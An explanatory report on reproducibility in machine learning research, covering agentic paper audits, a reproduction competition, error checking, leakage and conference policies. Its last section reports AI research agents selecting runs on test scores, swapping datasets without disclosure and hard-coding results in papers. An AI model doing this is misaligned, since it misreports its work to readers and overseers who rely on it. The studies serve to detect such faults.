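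Many of the failures reflect the limits of the audit. SAI's agents reproduced 28 to 30 per cent of the median paper's claims, depending on the minimum number of claims SAI required. The median rose to between 42 and 50 per cent when SAI left out experiments that its agents never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Cost is part of the reason. 机器之心 reports that SAI estimates a complete rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Other failures came from missing files, incomplete instructions and broken software dependencies. Four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can now repeat those experiments.

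SAI also found contradictions unrelated to computing power. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31 per cent trained, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers, but the published code contained neither that judge nor any script that could produce the scores. These contradictions may be mistakes in assembling the release, but a reader can confirm them without rerunning anything.

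SAI's business is reviewing research, so it has some interest in showing that ordinary peer review misses problems. Neither press account mentions people checking a sample of its verdicts, a check like the one Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Without such a check, it is hard to know how many of the unreproduced claims an experienced researcher could have reproduced with the same files.

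The other project was an open competition run from 15 July to 2 August by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, which makes software for reproducing papers. The goal, according to Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, was to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the conference. Participants chose papers, set their agents to work and published a logbook of each attempt, and an automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim.

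In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports on behalf of Hugging Face that the 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about a third of those the conference had accepted. The judge found at least one claim verified in 51 per cent of the papers and every claim verified in 266 papers, or 12 per cent. In 23 per cent, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because files were missing or participants had tested the claim only on a small scale.

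Some of the errors were real and would have been hard for a reviewer to spot. Participants found a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code trained the model on a different objective from the one in its theory. In another case, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equal in length, had distorted the evaluation. Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. But participants also announced falsifications that review showed to be wrong. Abid concludes that agents still need people to spot faulty assumptions.

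### Why the success rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Sample | Method | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 papers relevant to his software library | One person wrote new code | More than 75% of a paper's claims supported | 63.5% of papers |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22 of 30 highly cited papers | Authors' code where shared, otherwise new code; up to 40 hours each | At least one experiment with the same result or conclusion | 50% of papers (86% with code and data, 33% with data only) |
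| SAI | 168 ICML 2026 oral papers, with results for 92 or 105 | Agents reran the experiments | More than 40%, or more than 80%, of claims reproduced | 34 papers above 40%, 8 above 80% |
| Hugging Face and alphaXiv | 2,226 ICML 2026 papers chosen by participants | Participants' agents, with an automated judge | At least one claim verified, or all of them | 51% of papers, or 12% |

Suppose the student with the new learning rule publishes a paper with five claims, each resting on one experiment. A checker confirms three, contradicts one and cannot test the last because a file is missing. The paper fails Raff's standard because 60 per cent is below the 75 per cent threshold. Gundersen and colleagues would call it a partial success and count it among the reproduced papers. It would fall between SAI's 40 and 80 per cent marks. In the competition, it would count both among the 51 per cent of papers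 with a verified claim and among the 23 per cent with a falsified or contested one. The four rates therefore measure different things, and averaging them would not give a meaningful reproduction rate.

The samples differ as well. Highly cited papers and papers chosen for oral talks are probably better than average, but they may also be harder to rerun if they used more computing. Competitors had a reason to choose papers that their agents could finish quickly. The competition's two leading entrants published 363 and 352 logbooks in 19 days, according to a commenter on a post by the runner-up, ProCreations. At about 19 a day each, they had little time to check them by hand.

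A failed run is also much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose that 90 of every 100 claims are true, and that an agent reproduces half of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones. On average, it will confirm 45 true claims and 0.5 false ones, so about 99 per cent of the claims it confirms are true. It will fail to reproduce 45 true claims and 9.5 false ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 90 to about 83 per cent. A contradiction between the code and the text, such as the 0.77 per cent that should have been 6.31, is far stronger evidence against a claim than a failed run.

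Many experiments in ICML papers are too expensive to repeat at full size, so participants in the competition sometimes ran reduced versions. The rules published by Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification and one for a "toy" reproduction, meaning a test on part of the data or with a far weaker model. Replacing a commercial language model with an open one of a similar class did not make a reproduction a toy, unless the original model was the paper's own contribution. That rule made many papers affordable to test, but a result may depend on the exact model. Results can also change with scale, as they did in the first re-test of optimisers against AdamW, so a small test may not show what happens at the original size.

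Abid counts 242 papers on which independent teams produced conflicting results. The commenter who replied to ProCreations rebuilt the leaderboard from its public records and found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that the judge had marked both verified and falsified. For 142 of the runner-up's 267 falsifications, another participant's agent had verified an identically worded claim.

One of these conflicts concerned a mathematical statement about a setting, α, which could take values up to and including 2/3. The runner-up's agent tested 2/3 itself on networks of 60 different widths and found that the statement failed there. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that the statement held. This agent had also noticed a miss at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The same judge model graded each logbook on the evidence it contained, and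 both verdicts were reasonable on that basis. Counting the verdicts would have given a tie, but the runner-up had run the better experiment, since a single failure inside the stated range refutes a general statement.

Figures that count papers with "at least one" such claim also rise with the number of attempts. The competition produced about three logbooks per paper, and the leading entrants' logbooks covered about five claims each. If a judge wrongly declared 1.7 per cent of true claims falsified, and its errors were independent, then with 15 verdicts per paper about 23 per cent of completely correct papers would receive at least one false falsification. Some of the falsifications were certainly right, but the real error rate is unknown, so the 23 per cent cannot be taken as the share of papers with a false claim. The number of attempts per paper also makes the 51 per cent a low bar.

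### Mistakes in the text of published papers

Some mistakes can be found by reading a paper, without its code. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to look for such mistakes in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). The search covered only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculated table or a reference to the wrong equation, and ignored questions of novelty or experimental design. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes. Another tried to remove the false alarms and marked the mistakes that could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

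The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2 per cent of the papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose 55 per cent, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and the average for ICLR papers rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54 per cent of the flags. Most flags were minor, but 30.8 per cent of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that the checker classed as potentially substantive. In the headline, 程 says that 99.2 per cent of top papers have problems but doesn't mention that a mistyped cross-reference is enough to put a paper in that group.

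To measure false alarms, the researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers themselves. They confirmed 263, so 16.8 per cent were false. One false alarm arose because the software that converted the paper to text dropped a square root sign, making a correct formula wrong. The researchers chose the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive flag, so the rate may differ in other papers.

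The checker also missed 40 per cent of the 90 mistakes that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers. If both rates held for ordinary papers, the average NeurIPS paper from 2025 would contain about eight mistakes. The checker would find five of them and raise one false alarm. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Judging whether a mistake matters is less objective than confirming that it exists. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker called 76 substantive and the human reviewers called 86 substantive, but only 62 were called substantive by both. Bianchi and colleagues therefore advise caution with these counts.

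Confirmed mistakes can undermine a paper's theoretical results. A graph neural network takes in a graph, which is a set of points with links between them, and produces an output. One paper claimed to prove that such a network would always give different outputs for different graphs if its component functions had a certain property. A human reviewer found a counterexample using two graphs, each with two points and no links. The network changes the values in the first graph from 0 and 2 to 1 and 3, and those in the second from 1 and 3 to 0 and 2. It pools the starting and final values, so both graphs give the set 0, 1, 2, 3, and the theorem is false. In a paper on control theory, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

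Longer papers do not explain the whole rise at NeurIPS. From 2024, the conference required authors to put appendices in the main file, which gave the checker more pages to search. Bianchi and colleagues therefore reran it on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The number of flagged mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially substantive one still rose. The researchers show this remaining increase only in a chart and do not say how much of the 55 per cent rise it accounts for.

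Chance is also unlikely to explain the rise from 3.8 to 5.9. With 100 papers from each year, the difference is about seven standard errors, if papers varied as much at NeurIPS as in the whole sample. But the researchers report a single false-alarm rate for all years. Part of the rise would come from the checker if it raises more false alarms on recent papers, for example because authors now fit more formulas into ten pages. More formulas per page would also produce more real mistakes, even if authors were no more careless than before.

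The checker can also suggest corrections. It offered one for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and reviewers judged 157 of these right. That is 75.8 per cent of the corrections offered and 65 per cent of the mistakes, although the abstract gives 75.8 per cent as the share of identified mistakes correctly fixed. A check costs less than 50 cents per paper, compared with SAI's $8,900 for a median rerun, and authors could run one before they submit. It would not show whether their baseline was weak or how many runs they had left out.

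### Data leakage

A paper can pass all of these checks and still report a score inflated by leakage. Suppose a medical researcher has records of 40 patients, half of whom have a disease. Each record includes 1,000 yes-or-no measurements, none related to the disease. Any one measurement will match the diagnosis in about 20 patients by chance.

In a hypothetical study, a researcher has 1,000 measurements for each of 40 patients, and each measurement matches the diagnosis half the time, by chance. She compares every measurement with the diagnosis in all 40 patients and keeps the one that matches best. A particular measurement has only about a 0.11 per cent chance of matching in 30 or more patients, but there is a two-in-three chance that at least one of the 1,000 does. Suppose the best one matches in exactly 30. She then sets aside ten patients at random as a test set, trains a classifier on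 the other 30 and tests it on the ten. Because the measurement matches in three-quarters of all the patients, it will match in about three-quarters of the ten, so she can expect to report about 75 per cent accuracy, even though the classifier would be right only half the time on new patients.

Although the classifier never trained on the ten test patients, information about them leaked in earlier, when she used their diagnoses to choose the measurement. If she had set the ten aside first and chosen using only the other 30, her measurement would have matched the diagnosis in about five of the ten, and she would have seen that it was worthless. The retracted study that claimed to identify suicidal thoughts from brain scans had a fault of this kind.

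Leakage has other causes. If a fifth of the test images are copies of training images, a model that is right on 70 per cent of new images and on all the copies will score 76 per cent. Putting scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets can also inflate the score, because the model can learn to recognise the patient. A model that predicts high blood pressure may have access to patients' prescriptions, which reveal the answer for anyone already treated for it. If a researcher shuffles records from several years before dividing them into training and test sets, the model can use later events to predict earlier ones.

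Because a rerun repeats the leak, SAI would count the 75 per cent in the example as reproduced. To find the leak, a checker has to read the code and see when the researcher divided the data. The papers that did not explain how they divided their data were therefore hard both to reproduce and to check for leakage.

Researchers with small samples may go without a test set. Gundersen and colleagues did so when they trained a simple classifier to tell reproducible papers from irreproducible ones by the problems they had found. They reported 91 per cent accuracy on the same 22 papers they had used for training. With 20 types of problem as features, almost as many as there were papers, a classifier could score well even if most of the features were irrelevant. The researchers disclosed that they had dropped the test set because the sample was small, and they used the classifier only to rank the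 problems, but the ranking still needs to be confirmed on a new sample of papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan published the best-known survey of leakage in 2023, counting 294 affected papers in 17 fields that use machine learning as a research tool. They collected cases that other researchers had already uncovered, so the count is a minimum and does not show what share of papers in a field has the problem. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had appeared to far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

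## Checklists, reproducibility tracks and published corrections

Conference organisers have tried to prevent such faults by asking authors to release their code and answer standard questions about their experiments. Other remedies apply later, during review or after someone finds a mistake in a published paper. Under some of these measures, authors only declare that they followed good practice, while others give authors a reason to follow it or give someone else a reason to check.

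### The 2019 NeurIPS programme

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a code policy, a reproducibility checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. NeurIPS expected but did not require code from accepted papers that introduced a new algorithm, and authors had until the final version to supply it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) compared the share of papers with code at three conferences.

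| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | With code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Optional | not reported | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for new algorithms | 40% | 74.4% |

The rise in code sharing at NeurIPS is the programme's clearest measured effect, but there was no comparison group. ICML reached 67 per cent in the same year with a differently worded policy, so code sharing may have been spreading anyway. Some company researchers had objected that their code was proprietary, but the policy did not deter companies from submitting. Many of them left code out of the first submission and released it after acceptance.

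Most reviewers made little use of the code. In a NeurIPS survey, reviewers said in 5,298 responses that a paper came with code, but they had looked at it in only 2,255 of those and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 responses, the paper had no code and the reviewer wished it did.

The checklist answers were less informative. Researchers answered that they had clearly defined the statistics they reported in 87 per cent of submissions, yet for 36 per cent they answered that error bars did not apply. Only 9 per cent of submissions listed theory as their main subject, so at least three-quarters of the "not applicable" answers came from other papers.

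Pineau and her co-authors had only one direct check on whether authors answered truthfully. At least one reviewer confirmed that code was provided for 71.5 per cent of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. The rest may include both false answers and papers whose reviewers never looked. Pineau and her colleagues listed the accuracy of the answers as an open question and found no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers. Of the reviewers, 34 per cent found the checklist useful.

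There is some indirect evidence for checklists from medical journals. Pineau and colleagues cite a review which found that CONSORT, a reporting checklist for randomised trials, made published reports more complete. More complete reports are easier to check, though they may still contain errors.

### What NeurIPS asks authors now

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the 2019 list with a broader one that also covers ethics. Some of the wording comes directly from the older checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors must now include their answers in the same file as the paper, so anyone who downloads the paper can read them. Four of the questions directly concern the problems described so far.

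| Subject | What authors declare | What a truthful "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | The abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope | Whether the authors left out contrary results |
| Limitations | The paper describes them | Whether the authors looked for serious ones |
| Code | Readers have the code, data and instructions for the main results | Whether the code is correct |
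| Statistical significance | The paper gives error bars or equivalent information | How many runs the authors dropped, and how well they tuned the baseline |

NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* (2026) gives sensible guidance against overclaiming. Claims should match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize", and authors may mention a larger goal only if they make clear that they have not reached it. The doctoral student who tested her learning rule on two networks and one benchmark would violate this guidance if she wrote that her rule improves image classifiers, but she could sincerely believe that she had followed it.

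Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS suggests using the checklist when writing reviews. It also tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection and to reward authors for being open about limitations. Some authors have good reasons for answering "no". *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a report on an experiment with NeurIPS's own reviewing, withheld its data because the data could identify individual authors. NeurIPS (2022) also accepted proprietary code as a reason.

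This leniency is reasonable, because authors who expected a "no" to sink their paper would have a motive to answer "yes" falsely. But it also means the checklist puts little pressure on authors, since a "no" has few consequences for them and a false "yes" has none unless someone compares it with their code.

Language-processing conferences are stricter. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for several of them, rejects submissions without review if authors systematically fail to justify their checklist answers or point to the relevant part of the paper. Misleading answers can lead to the same penalty, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). ACL Rolling Review also began publishing the answers that year, expecting this to make authors more careful.

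NeurIPS (2024) recruited authors for a study in which a language model compared their checklist answers with the text of their papers. This can catch an author who claims to have reported error bars when her tables have none, but it can't show whether her code produces those tables.

### Comparing the paper with the code

Iversen and colleagues audited a random sample of 100 NeurIPS 2025 main-track papers with experiments. A language-model agent searched each paper's code for the parts that produced its results, and a separate pass tried to refute the agent's findings. Code was retrievable for 87 papers. For only 8 per cent of papers, the agent found code that produced every result it traced.

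The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Eleven machine learning researchers then examined 120 findings from 30 papers. They judged two findings (1.7 per cent) to be incorrect, and 10 per cent to be either incorrect or trivial. If the other findings were of similar quality, about 550 of the 609 would be correct and non-trivial.

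The 1.7 per cent figure measures false alarms and does not show how many discrepancies the agent missed. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a Stanford presentation, reports that the best system on another test found 46.7 per cent of 92 known discrepancies between papers and code. That task was different, but the result suggests that the agent could have overlooked many problems.

Only part of the audit is relevant to whether authors answer the checklist truthfully. Missing code is the most relevant finding, because an author who says readers can reproduce her main results is wrong if the script for her main table is absent. But the 8 per cent figure covers every traced result, and NeurIPS asks only about the main ones, so an author could leave out the code for a minor appendix figure and still truthfully answer "yes". The 13 papers without retrievable code may also have truthful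 answers, since their authors could have answered "no" and given a reason.

A checklist cannot detect bugs that the person filling it in hasn't noticed. An author who doesn't know that her evaluation script drops the hardest test images can answer every question honestly and still report a wrong result. To measure false declarations, Iversen and colleagues would need to compare each answer with the code for the results it covers, and their published summary includes no such comparison.

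### How much reviewers can check

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. The article gives the increase as more than 220 per cent, but it is 128 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a news report of over 27,000 submissions in 2025. The 21,575 figure covers only valid main-track submissions, so the larger one may include other tracks or unfinished papers.

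Each submission gets at least three reviewers, which meant just over three papers for each of the 20,518 reviewers in 2025. Gundersen and colleagues allowed up to 40 hours to reproduce a single paper. A reviewer who spent 40 hours on each of three papers would need three full working weeks, unpaid, during a review period that lasts only several weeks.

NeurIPS has strengthened its penalties for poor reviewing. Under its 2026 rules, late reviewers cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they finish reviewing, and NeurIPS can reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to submit a competent review on time. They still have no reason to spend a weekend running the code, since they face no penalty for missing a bug and get little credit for finding one.

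Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. Pineau and colleagues report that 57 per cent of the papers accepted by one group were rejected by the other. If both groups had chosen at random, with the same acceptance rate of 22.5 per cent, that figure would have been 77.5 per cent. With so much luck involved, a student may reasonably doubt that spending an extra month tuning her baseline will improve her chances of acceptance.

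GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated text, found evidence that reviewers do little checking. It examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and reported at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. One paper credited a source to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another contained 15 invented references. The Decoder notes that GPTZero was using the analysis to promote a citation checker.

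Checking a reference takes about a minute, so reviewers who miss an invented one are unlikely to find an error that takes hours to uncover. But reviewers may regard the reference list as the author's job and spend their time on the method. The 51 papers are also only about 1 per cent of those examined, and an invented citation in the introduction doesn't make the experiments wrong.

In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS treats invented citations as a breach of its code of conduct and holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, including text written by a language model. The rule against invented citations could work well because software can easily detect them and authors can easily avoid them. Software cannot easily detect a training run that an author left out without saying so, and authors cannot easily avoid leaving runs out.

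Conferences are beginning to use language models to help check papers. The Stanford presentation lists a trial at AAAI, another large AI conference, in which 22,977 papers received an additional AI review. According to the presentation, no comparable system yet reruns numerical experiments at that scale.

### When a published paper turns out to be wrong

What happens to a flawed conference paper after publication depends mostly on its authors, who have only a short period for minor changes. NeurIPS can investigate breaches of its code of ethics at any time and punish them. It can also revoke a paper's publication status if no author registers and presents it in person. When it investigates misconduct, it may share information with other conferences, even after publication. These powers do little to help an author who finds an honest mistake a year later and wants to tell readers.

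By contrast, ACM, a computing society that publishes journals and conference proceedings, has a formal policy covering withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal. It removes papers only in the most serious cases, and even then it keeps the citation page so that readers can see the paper existed.

Without such a procedure, corrections end up scattered. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The paper that introduced it has almost 14,000 citations, but one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. A reader can learn this only by piecing together comments from several websites. Even a published critique may reach few people. One response published in the online journal Distill has about 2 per cent as many citations as the well-known paper it criticises.

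Users publicly report many problems on GitHub, the website where most researchers share their code. *ReproRepo* (2026) searched 12,686 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR and found 7,553 reports of reproducibility problems, covering 1,149 papers. The other 91 per cent of papers may also have problems. Reports were concentrated in a small number of heavily used repositories, and a flawed paper whose code nobody runs will have no reports.

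These reports can still help, because authors sometimes reply. Pineau and colleagues cite Raff's finding that he reproduced 85 per cent of papers when the authors helped him and 4 per cent when they did not respond. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, so the gap may exaggerate the value of a reply. But if the authors' help explains even part of the gap, some papers that seem impossible to reproduce are only badly documented, and need only corrected instructions that later readers can find.

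### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit evidence that an influential paper was wrong or misleading, reviewers would assess it, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper. The original authors could respond during review. In 2021, NeurIPS created a track for another kind of neglected work, datasets and benchmarks, partly because researchers had too little incentive to publish it.

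The proposal covers more than failed reproductions. In one of its examples, a paper that won an outstanding paper award at ICML 2022 claimed that a way of condensing training data also protected people's privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline. They also found a flaw that rerunning the original code would not have exposed. The proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove, so it was worthless even if every step was valid.

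As an example, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote a separate critique of a paper by Nguyen and colleagues that ICLR had selected for an oral presentation in 2025. They re-examined the paper's evidence, ran further experiments with its code and concluded that the evidence did not support its central claim. The critique shows what a submission to the track might contain, and that shared code makes a detailed critique possible. It is weak evidence of how well the track would judge disputes, because they chose the target and wrote the critique themselves.

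Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might use a refutations track for petty complaints or to attack rivals, so they propose that reviewers reject submissions about minor details or about people instead of research. They also acknowledge that a refutation can be wrong. One group of critics claimed that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. Some researchers may consider a new track unnecessary, since the main conferences already accept important critiques and have given one an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply, on largely anecdotal evidence, that such papers are harder to get past reviewers, who are often indifferent to the work being criticised.

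The track's purpose also creates a risk of bias. If the track publishes only refutations, a critic who finds a paper sound has nothing to submit. The bias would be the same as when researchers publish only successful experiments, but it would run against the original authors. At the rates in that earlier example, 36 per cent of the refutations would be mistaken. Careful review and the authors' replies would remove some of these. Publishing confirmations as well would show readers how often papers are found sound when checked.

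### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has since adopted a track that accepts studies confirming earlier results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as an exercise in which volunteers, many of them students on university courses, picked a paper and tried to reproduce it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the challenge's latest edition would be an official conference track, the first time reproducibility studies have had a dedicated place at a major machine learning conference.

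Researchers must first have their study accepted by the journal TMLR, which judges papers on whether the evidence supports their claims and whether some of its readers would find the work interesting. TMLR does not require a new method or a record score, so a careful reproduction can meet its standard whatever the outcome. The challenge's organisers then check briefly that the study fits the track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires a study to concern work published since the start of 2025 and to have been accepted by TMLR between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. NeurIPS planned to notify successful authors on 7 October 2026, ahead of the conference in December.

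Requiring TMLR's approval first spares NeurIPS reviewers extra work and gives authors time to improve their papers. A doctoral student who spends four months reproducing someone else's method can now get both a journal paper and a presentation at a leading conference. This changes the incentives, but only to a limited extent. The studies appear in TMLR rather than the NeurIPS proceedings, so a hiring committee may value them less than a main-track paper.

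The restriction to recent papers directs attention to claims that other groups are still building on, but it excludes older papers that the field relies on, such as Doc2Vec. The call also does not provide for attaching a failed reproduction to the original paper, so a reader who downloads that paper may never learn that somebody tried and failed to repeat the result.

### What a careless author risks

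The reproducibility track rewards people who check papers but does little to deter researchers from publishing weak ones. In the 2019 challenge, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12 per cent of those NeurIPS had accepted, and 84 reports went to reviewers. Suppose the student's paper reports only her best three seeds. Volunteers would probably not have chosen it, and if one had tried and failed to reproduce her result, the paper would have stayed in the proceedings unchanged. A critique in the refutations track would be a greater threat to her because readers would find it next to her paper. However, the track emphasises influential work, so most authors would still have little to fear.

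Releasing code affects ordinary authors more than answering a checklist does. Once the code is public, anyone can compare it with the paper, and an AI agent can now do so at reasonable cost. But if a conference only encourages release, authors can still publish incomplete code, as most in the NeurIPS 2025 sample seem to have done.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a way to hold authors to their declarations. Authors state which results their code should reproduce and under what conditions. An agent then inspects the code, runs it where feasible and compares the output with the paper. If it finds a problem, it drafts a request for clarification or repair. A human reviewer must approve the request before the authors receive it, which guards against false alarms like those in the ICML competition. The authors must then respond,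 and the agent checks the revised code.

Under this system, an author who overstates what her code can do is likely to get a request to fix it, so a careful answer spares her extra work. The agent also lists what it could not verify, such as an experiment that exceeded the conference's computing budget. The system can still check only what authors submit. If the student deletes the results of seven seeds and uploads a script that runs the other three, the code will match the paper.

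## Selective reporting by AI research agents

Coding agents can write papers as well as check them. An AI research agent proposes a method, writes and runs the code, and drafts a manuscript from the results. Its software scores each attempt and builds on the one with the highest score. If good test results raise that score, the agent is selecting the best of many runs, and the result it reports will be too high for the same reason as the student's best run out of ten. The student knows about the other nine runs, but someone who reads only the agent's manuscript may not know there were any others.

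### Two systems on an invented task

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The chip company AMD developed the first with partners, and Sakana developed the second (Undark, 2026). A paper by The AI Scientist v2 had passed peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. The researchers invented a task that could not have been in the training data of the agents' language models. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted only if it fits a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

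To find out what the systems select for, the researchers collected 20 projects with five attempts each. Within each project, the attempts ranked in the same order on the training, test and validation data (validation data are examples kept aside for choosing between versions). The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran each system's selection step 200 times on the original records and 200 times on the altered ones. A step that ignored test scores would make much the same choices both times.

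| System | Attempt chosen | Original records | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores clearly affected both systems' choices. This may be partly sensible, since a researcher would also distrust a model that did well in validation and badly on the test. But using the test score to select a model is a form of leakage. The experiment used edited records, so it measures the systems' tendency to do this, not how often finished papers report a lucky run.

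According to a summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), agents in Owen's 2026 case study, InnovationEval, made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset and barely disclosed this. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems trained on the test set. They randomly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, so a model that hadn't trained on them should score at most about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system had trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 per cent in four of its 20 runs. In those four runs and one other, it had generated its own data or used only part of the data supplied. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, one of which had an unremarkable score of 66 per cent. The papers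 from those two runs didn't disclose the change, and neither did some of The AI Scientist v2's papers. The reason recorded in one of Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping, which would have been a legitimate shortcut if the paper had mentioned it.

Some of the systems' other choices followed the order in which the instructions listed the options. When Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to choose four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. In all 20 runs with one ordering of two accuracy measures, it reported only the first, including in ten runs where the researchers had made the second look better. The AI Scientist v2, however, favoured easier datasets when the list showed the best earlier score for each one. The easiest of five difficulty levels then made up 47 per cent of its choices, compared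 with 18 per cent when the list left those scores out.

The researchers then used a separate language model to detect four kinds of fault. For each kind, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They had planted some of the faults themselves by editing code and logs. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For selective reporting, its accuracy rose from 54 to 70 per cent.

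Even with the logs, the checker wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a fault, the checker would flag about 8 faulty papers and 27 sound ones in every 100, so a person would have to review each flag.

Press reports of a talk Shah gave in May 2026 used stronger language than the paper. Library Learning Space (2026) referred to "making up data", and NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper describes agents switching datasets without disclosing it, and attributes this to a preference for quick ways to get high scores.

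According to NDTV, Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were "worth taking seriously" but that such systems already carry disclaimers about the need for human oversight. Jeff Clune, who works on The AI Scientist, said his team does not advise people to publish its output as is. This advice is reasonable, but users who follow it have to read the code and logs, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

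### Checking AI-written papers against their code

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, examined 144 AI-written papers with available code. A coding agent extracted 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results, and checked each against the code, running it when reading was not enough. The agent verified 50.0 per cent of the claims, judged 21.2 per cent to be fabrications and could not settle the other 28.8 per cent.

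FabScore counts any contradiction between a paper and its code or results as fabrication, whatever the cause. Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, only 206 involved a reported number that was itself wrong. In 1,174 cases, the code did not run the experiment the paper described. About a quarter of these came from wrong formulas, which could be ordinary bugs, but 45 per cent came from simulated or hard-coded values that replaced part of the experiment. For example, one conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5 per cent, but its script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, so the error bars measured only that noise.

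| Source of papers | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science (2025), accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science (2025), rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
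| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Agents4Science was a conference for papers on which AI had done most of the work. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports that the conference accepted 48 of 314 submissions after AI and human review.

The overall rate of 21.2 per cent depends heavily on the mix of papers, since the 27 rejected submissions account for half of the fabricated claims. The accepted submissions look much better partly because FabScore could not settle most of their claims. Of those it could settle, 37 per cent were fabrications. People also helped with the research for the conference papers, so the agents may not be responsible for every mismatch.

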